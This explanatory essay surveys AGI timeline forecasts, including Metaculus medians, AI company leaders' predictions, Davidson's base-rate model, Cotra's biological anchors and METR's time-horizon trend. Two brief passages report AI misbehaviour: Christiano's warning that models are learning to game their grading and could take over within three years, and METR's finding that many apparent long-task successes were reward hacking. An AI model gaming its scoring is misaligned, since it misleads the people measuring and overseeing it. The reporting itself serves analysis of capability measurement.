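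A forecast that bundles several tests comes true only when a system has passed all of them. If a forecaster gave each of four unrelated tests an 80 percent chance by 2030, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Longterm Wiki, assessing models from 2024 and 2025, judged them closest on language and reasoning and furthest behind on robotics and coding. Coding has improved greatly since, so the general AI date may now depend largely on when robots can assemble model cars.

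In mid-2026, the latest date available, Metaculus's median forecasts were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving between March 2028 and October 2036. The forecast dates had first moved later and then earlier again.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
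| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first row uses Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* as of December 2024 and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) as of February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the April 2033 date from February 2026, and another copy of the Metaculus site gives the June 2028 date. In the roughly five months after February 2026, the general AI date moved almost two and a half years earlier, but it was still seven months later than in early 2025. Comparing only the early 2025 and final dates would suggest that forecasters had hardly changed their minds.

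About 1,900 people have forecast the general AI date, but anyone can join, and people who already find AGI plausible may be more likely to do so. They also have little immediate reason to be careful, because they won't get a final score until a system passes the four tests or the question closes in 2199. The gap between their forecast of 2030 and the LEAP superforecasters' 2047 may not reflect a disagreement about technology, since the tests and LEAP's definition describe different systems.

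Other forecasts on the site suggest that users don't expect the economy to be transformed as soon as an AI passes the tests. The median forecast of world economic growth for five years after AGI was 7.4 percent a year, roughly double the usual rate, though only 35 people had answered that question.

### Dates from company leaders

Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than LEAP's experts. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and in August 2025 expected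 something that could reasonably be called AGI in five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

These are different milestones, and none of the four statements includes a full probability distribution. "Probably" implies a probability above 50 percent, but a date introduced with "maybe" could be well before the speaker's median.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target like this shows what a company is organising its work around, but not how likely it thinks success is. Managers may choose a date they expect to miss because it makes people work faster. Meeting the target also wouldn't necessarily mean reaching the SAR milestone.

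### Christiano's warning and "AGI 2027"

*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

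This is a forecast of a disaster, but it implies something about timing, because AI can't take over before it is capable of doing so:

P(takeover by late 2029) = P(capable AI by then) × P(takeover by then | capable AI)

The chance of capable AI can't be lower than the chance of AI takeover, so Christiano's warning implies at least a substantial probability of extremely powerful AI within three years. For example, if "high risk" meant 20 percent, and Christiano thought capable AI would take over in half the cases where it was built, the implied chance of capable AI by late 2029 would be 40 percent. Christiano gave neither number. That AI might not meet LEAP's definition, since a system could be dangerous without being good at every office job.

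The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction comes with no definition, so nobody will be able to score it. The omission is odd because the report normally includes grades for the previous year's predictions. Of the last ten, it lists two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them.

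The chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2027 depends on how AGI is defined. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasts gave weakly general AI a slightly better than even chance of arriving by then, and general AI less than a 25 percent chance. LEAP's experts gave AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century.

### Inside knowledge and its price

Unlike panelists, company leaders see models before release, unpublished experimental results, and plans for the next few training runs. This should help them most with forecasts for the next year or two. Todd found that their recent forecasts were only slightly too early, whereas superforecasters' were the furthest behind.

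Leaders of AI companies also have a strong interest in early dates. Their companies have to persuade investors to pay for enormous data centres years before the revenue arrives, and a near date for AGI helps with both fundraising and recruitment. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* compared listening to these leaders on AGI with listening to tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. The comparison is too simple, because tobacco executives had reason to deny that their product was dangerous, while several AI leaders have warned publicly about theirs. Such warnings may make a product sound powerful, but they also invite regulation.

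Commercial interest can't explain why the leaders disagree. Altman and Hassabis both need money and staff for very expensive research, yet Hassabis's range began about where Altman's ended. It also doesn't explain early dates from people with no AI company to promote, such as Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and still expects AGI within a few years.

Selection may matter more, because people who thought AGI was fifty years away had little reason to start a company to build it. Those who did start one have spent years among colleagues who share their expectations. People outside the companies who publish dates are also unusual, since someone who thinks the question premature is unlikely to publish one. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasts from 2023 to April 2026 by researchers and company leaders, including Amodei and Hassabis. Its author wrote it because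 so many researchers had published two or more precise forecasts. Published forecasts can still differ widely. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

LEAP partly tests whether working in the industry leads people to forecast earlier dates. In its first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry panelists and those of computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The result is therefore good evidence about the wider industry but weak evidence about the few people who have seen the newest models.

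## Forecasts from base rates and from the computing power of the brain

Before 2025, the leading forecasts of transformative AI that used an explicit method were two reports from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of AI. Tom Davidson started from how long ambitious research projects usually take. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a serious chance of such AI within ten or twenty years. Neither method relies much on what current systems can do, and the dates from both now look too late.

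### Each year of research as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that founded the field of AI. Once a year, this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI, meaning programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that researchers will build AGI in the next few years.

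One old way to estimate the chance of AGI is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes complete ignorance about the chance of success in any one trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 years of research without AGI up to 2020 as failures, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and 20 percent for the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, which is absurd for a hard research project.

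Davidson keeps the structure and changes the starting point. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). To find the chance of m further failures in a row, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1) = (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1)

The chance of success within m years is one minus this:

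P(AGI within m years) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. By 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6 percent. At the ends of his preferred range, an N of 100 gives 5.6 percent and an N of 1,000 gives 0.9 percent.

The forecast depends almost entirely on N. Seventy years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, so the formula gives a very low number only if one would have expected in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries. Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to build. For example, he lists 11 major advances that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all such arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative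 priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, was harsher, arguing that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" that could be assigned a chance.

### Counting researchers or computation

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a calendar year is an odd choice of trial. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, which counts each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial. A year contains about ten trials if that total grows by 10 percent, and about 18 if it grows by 20 percent. A third definition counts percentage increases in the computation used for the largest systems.

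Counting researchers or computation instead of years raises the probability, because the field is growing quickly and each coming year therefore contains many trials. With central first-trial chances, the probability of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 4 percent counting years, 8 percent counting researchers and 15 percent counting computation. The last figure rises to 28 percent with a high first-trial chance and a start date of 2000, around when a computer as powerful as the brain became affordable. Davidson gave each of the three definitions of a trial a weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, which gave a probability of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

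The person in isolation hears only whether AI systems amount to AGI, not how good they are, so 2026 counts as a failure just as 1966 does. Davidson deliberately left out the quality of systems to see what one should believe before considering it, and he listed the omission as one of the method's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it makes them too low, because the formula gives the same 2.6 percent for the next decade despite AI's recent results in mathematics.

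The method also makes no assumption about how a machine would learn an unfamiliar field or generalise beyond its training data, so it cannot include a forecaster's belief that continual learning is the last missing piece. It assumes only that each trial may supply whatever is missing. Davidson tested a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly chances came within a factor of two of the simple version's, because the number of remaining steps is unknown in the model.

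### Anchoring on the brain

Cotra's method extends an older one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, she describes how Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others in the 1990s compared the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers. They expected AGI between 2010 and 2030, when computing power equal to the brain's would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra thought this too early because a computer powerful enough to run a mind also needs the right program, and finding that program through training takes far more computing power than running it.

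The first step is to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly once a second. Counting one to ten arithmetic operations per firing gives a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra multiplies this by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, which outweighs the fact that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person. The transformative model she assumes therefore performs 10¹⁶ operations on each second's worth of material, which is about three or four words of reading.

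Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then works out the size of the model and the cost of training it. From the proportions of existing neural networks she infers about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Bigger models need more examples to learn from, so she uses this formula:

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company.

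For example, with a horizon H of 30 seconds and one example per parameter, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations, which matches Cotra's central figure for short horizons. Every tenfold increase in H means training takes ten times as many operations. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

That one letter contains most of her assumptions about learning. In 2020 she expected models trained on short horizons to do plenty of useful work, such as customer service, routine coding and research assistance. But evolution may have shaped some human abilities through feedback that took a generation to arrive, and a model might need similarly slow feedback to acquire them. Learning a new field quickly could be one of those abilities. On either view, enough training of a large enough network produces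 generalisation. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* disputed this, giving reasons why the network designs of 2022 might never scale to AGI.

Cotra also made estimates that don't depend on the formula. One is based on the operations a brain performs before full adulthood, taken as 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 10²⁴ operations. She raised this to 10²⁸, partly because human designs are inefficient and partly because the lower figure implied that existing models should already have been transformative. Another is based on evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out her calculation, which multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at any moment and by 10⁴ operations a second for an average animal, giving 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra assumed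 that the average animal's brain was similar to a nematode worm's.

The medians and weights below come from *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as one person's growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
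| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

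The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

### When a developer could afford it

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run, about $1 billion in 2025, would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Her estimated chance of transformative AI for any given year is the probability she assigned to the computation needed being less than a developer could afford by then.

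Cotra's forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. She defined transformative AI as AI that accelerates economic growth tenfold. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision, and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her personal median to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. Her reasons included a less demanding definition of transformative AI and more confidence that scaling up deep learning would produce it.

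Epoch AI compared these forecasts with others of the period, and its staff weighted each model by how far they trusted it.

| Model | What it extrapolates | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Affordable computation | 2031 | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Failed trials | 2044 | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Economic doublings between past leaps in growth | 2042 | after 2100 | 0.16 |
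| Insights | The pace of major discoveries | 2060 | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards scanning and simulating a brain | 2047 | 2064 | 0.03 |

The weighted average of the models reached a 50 percent probability of transformative AI in 2089. A similar average of people's judgements, including those of Metaculus users and Cotra herself, reached it in 2045. Epoch AI suspected that the people were relying on recent progress in machine learning, which most of the models left out. The people seem to have been right to consider that progress, though even 2045 is later than many forecasters now expect.

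### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025, researchers had five years of data to compare with Cotra's assumptions. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI on research itself. In the model's original inputs, effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 2.5-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 12-fold.

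Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of Cotra's error to algorithms. Alexander estimates that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected. (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply about 2.5-fold. The higher figure may reflect the rapid rise in spending she expected before then.) Her forecasts of prices and budgets were close, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, and their efficiency actually tripled annually. Over six years, that compounds to a gain of about 700-fold instead of fivefold.

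Cotra had acknowledged that her estimate of algorithmic progress was her weakest input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task no model can yet do. That adjustment explains less than a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, since even halving every 16 months implies only a 1.7-fold gain a year. Alexander attributes the rest to matching AlexNet having become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

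Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had spotted a related flaw. Cotra gave the required computation a range of 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) but entered the rates of progress as single values. Her distribution was therefore too narrow where uncertainty mattered most, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's figures for the model's inputs with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. It concludes that both would probably prove wrong, and that the tournament forecasters would be wrong by much more.

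Alexander writes that Crox got a date of 2030 by rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's own breakdown, the new growth rates only moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift to 2030 came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That estimate cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², but Crox admits that it is hard to ground in evidence.

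A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted another input, with no intent to deceive, until the date sounded reasonable again. Nobody can test this, but the inputs were uncertain enough to allow it.

### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum Less Wrong, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He thought the amount of computation in brains or in evolution was not a reliable guide to how much an engineered system would need, so forecasts based on it could produce almost any date. In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's paraphrase of the exchange, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

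*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, from 2026, defends this objection by considering when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. But if one guess has no connection to the quantity it is supposed to represent, estimating the other four carefully won't help. Averaging across several anchors only hides the problem. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, where over 90 percent of the computation happens in nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent.

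Holden Karnofsky gave the best reply in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but valued the method for limiting the range of plausible dates. Evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so designers who know what they are looking for should need less computation. If even the amount evolution used is within reach this century, it is hard to be confident that AGI is centuries away.

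The bound is less firm than it sounds. Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a working one and that a computer could search efficiently. Evolution also had a whole planet as its environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of the computation needed to simulate that environment, which range from a negligible addition up to 10⁶⁰ operations. Evolution may also have been lucky. Only an intelligent species could ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so the human case is weak evidence of how much computation a typical attempt would take.

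Alexander argues in defence that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a medium horizon would barely change the date. *Contra* compares this to an economist whose forecast for next year includes the Second Coming at one extreme and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. Nobody would trust the middle of that forecast either, even if its average looked sensible.

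If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year from the 10²³ operations that Alexander gives for GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, developers reach the short-horizon anchor around 2043, the medium one around 2049 and the evolution anchor around 2065. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the dates are 2029, 2031 and 2037. The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by a factor of a billion, yet at the faster rate they are only about nine years apart. Yudkowsky was right that the anchors do little to settle the date, but this also means that bad anchors damaged the forecast less than he feared, and the growth rate damaged it more.

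This holds only while growth lasts. Crox expects physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, after which a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the largest feasible training run at the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If better algorithms keep tripling what each operation can achieve every year, that run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ operations in Cotra's 2020 estimates, a little short of the medium-horizon anchor. If growth then slowed sharply, the choice of anchor would matter again.

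Developers have already passed the lifetime anchor. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ operations. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year for five years, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms, twice Cotra's median for a lifetime of learning. Yet economic growth has not sped up tenfold, and models that have processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime still lack some abilities that a person has by age 32.

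Yudkowsky also expected AGI before 2050 because he thought researchers would find some new approach that no extrapolation of computation could capture. Alexander sees no such break so far, but *Contra* points to test-time compute, which means letting a model reason at length before it answers. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times more training computation than the last. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. One commenter on the essay objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which leaves training computation as the main driver. The disagreement is partly about how big a change has to be to count as a new approach, but it also matters for anyone still using Cotra's method, because training computation is a poorer guide to a model's ability if much of that ability now comes from reasoning at the time of use.

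## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish

Forecasts based on computation depend on a guess about how much computation transformative AI would need. METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task models can finish, based on the time it would take a human. It has grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Forecasters extend the trend to longer tasks, and the AI Futures Project uses it to help estimate when the automated coder will arrive.

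### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check its result. In January 2026 the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

METR first hires human professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

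METR then runs a model on each task six times, using software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR normally counts these as failures.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

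This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty. The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.6, which is a shallow slope. The model's chance of success is 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

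METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work alone. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

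### Doubling times and recent readings

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. In the January 2026 version, the doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 95 percent interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. With the previous task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks made progress look faster.

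In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of 129 days and these readings from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
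| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a longer 80% horizon than either.

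METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

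### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon, so reaching it requires log₂(13.9), or 3.8, doublings. At 131 days each, the doublings take about 500 days, and the horizon would reach a month around June 2027. At 196 days each, they take about 750 days, and it would reach a month in early 2028.

The working-week result provides a rough check on the two rates. A 40-hour horizon is 1.7 doublings above 12 hours. At the faster rate, that should have taken about 230 days, until September 2026, and at the slower rate 340 days, until early 2027. The result published in November fits the faster rate better, though the task suite changed between the two measurements. A working month is just over two doublings above 40 hours, which would take seven to eight months at the latest rate.

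The choice of success rate affects the forecast more than the choice between these doubling times. At 80 percent success, Opus 4.6 can finish tasks of 70 minutes, and that length must double 7.2 times to reach a working month. At 131 days per doubling, that takes about 940 days, until the second half of 2028. A company that can easily check a model's work and discard the failures might find the 50 percent date useful, but one that has to rely on each result would need a success rate even higher than 80 percent.

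### If each doubling takes less time

With a constant doubling time, very long tasks always remain some way off. If progress in AI speeds up further progress, each doubling may take less time than the last, and the arithmetic changes completely. Suppose the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total is a geometric series:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

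If D is 131 days, infinitely many doublings take 1,310 days. With that period starting at Opus 4.6's release, the horizon would pass every finite length by about September 2029.

| Task length | Constant 131-day doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 500 days | 430 days |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 970 days | 710 days |
| A thousand working years | 2,270 days | 1,100 days |
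| Any length | Never | 1,310 days |

The two assumptions give dates only about ten weeks apart for when AI will finish tasks that take a working month, so data from the next year may not distinguish between the assumptions. For the longest tasks, the dates are years apart.

A model with an infinite horizon might still be unable to do some tasks. Its horizon could be infinite because extra length eventually stops making tasks harder, since someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one. In 2025 METR compared an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve is almost useless for estimating the ceiling.

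Later models strengthen the evidence for acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than three years later. If each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from about 190 days to about 90 over that period, close to METR's figures for the whole period and for models since 2024. But a single speed-up around 2024, when developers began relying more on reinforcement learning, would produce similar numbers. The 110-day doubling time reported in November fits a single speed-up better, since it would have been shorter than 90 days if doubling times had kept shrinking.

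### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the January suite. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, doesn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

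The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon could move a forecast by more than a year. At the faster rate, a horizon of one working month is about 190 days away if the true value is at the top of the interval, 60.6 hours, and about 650 days away if it is at the bottom, 5.3 hours.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, but a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about 160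 days. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger experts, which might also change the doubling time.

A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty relates to the time humans need for it. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so their growing horizons may have exaggerated their progress then. But this can't explain the later growth from Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon of one hour in February 2025 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later, which took 3.6 doublings of roughly 100 days each.

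Cheating, or reward hacking, also makes time horizons hard to measure. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report which found that at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when excluding those runs, and more than 270 hours when counting cheating as success. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 600 days of progress at the faster rate. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

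In October 2026, METR's page still listed several newer models without a published horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models and says it publishes an estimate once it is confident in it. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model and rating conceptual arguments. Such tests can show whether a model is useful for AI research, but they don't add a data point to the earlier time-horizon trend.

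### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human comparison group as small and biased. It also points out that no model in METR's original 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but METR accepts that its tasks are less messy than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. In METR's own research, models did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result.

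METR recommends comparing a model with a new employee or an outside contractor. An experienced employee already knows the project and could finish many of the tasks faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace eight hours of that person's work. The horizon also does not carry over directly to other fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

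If horizons for ordinary work were always, say, a tenth as long as benchmark horizons, a forecaster could add 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year, to the forecast. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Naam compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

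The size of Naam's gap depends partly on extrapolation. He estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure (that figure works out at about 12 minutes). The longest 80% horizon METR had measured in the October data was 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, though even that is about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign may be impossible. If 15 percent were, a model would need to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which would make its horizon look very short. Impossible tasks would explain slow growth less well, unless employees started assigning more of them.

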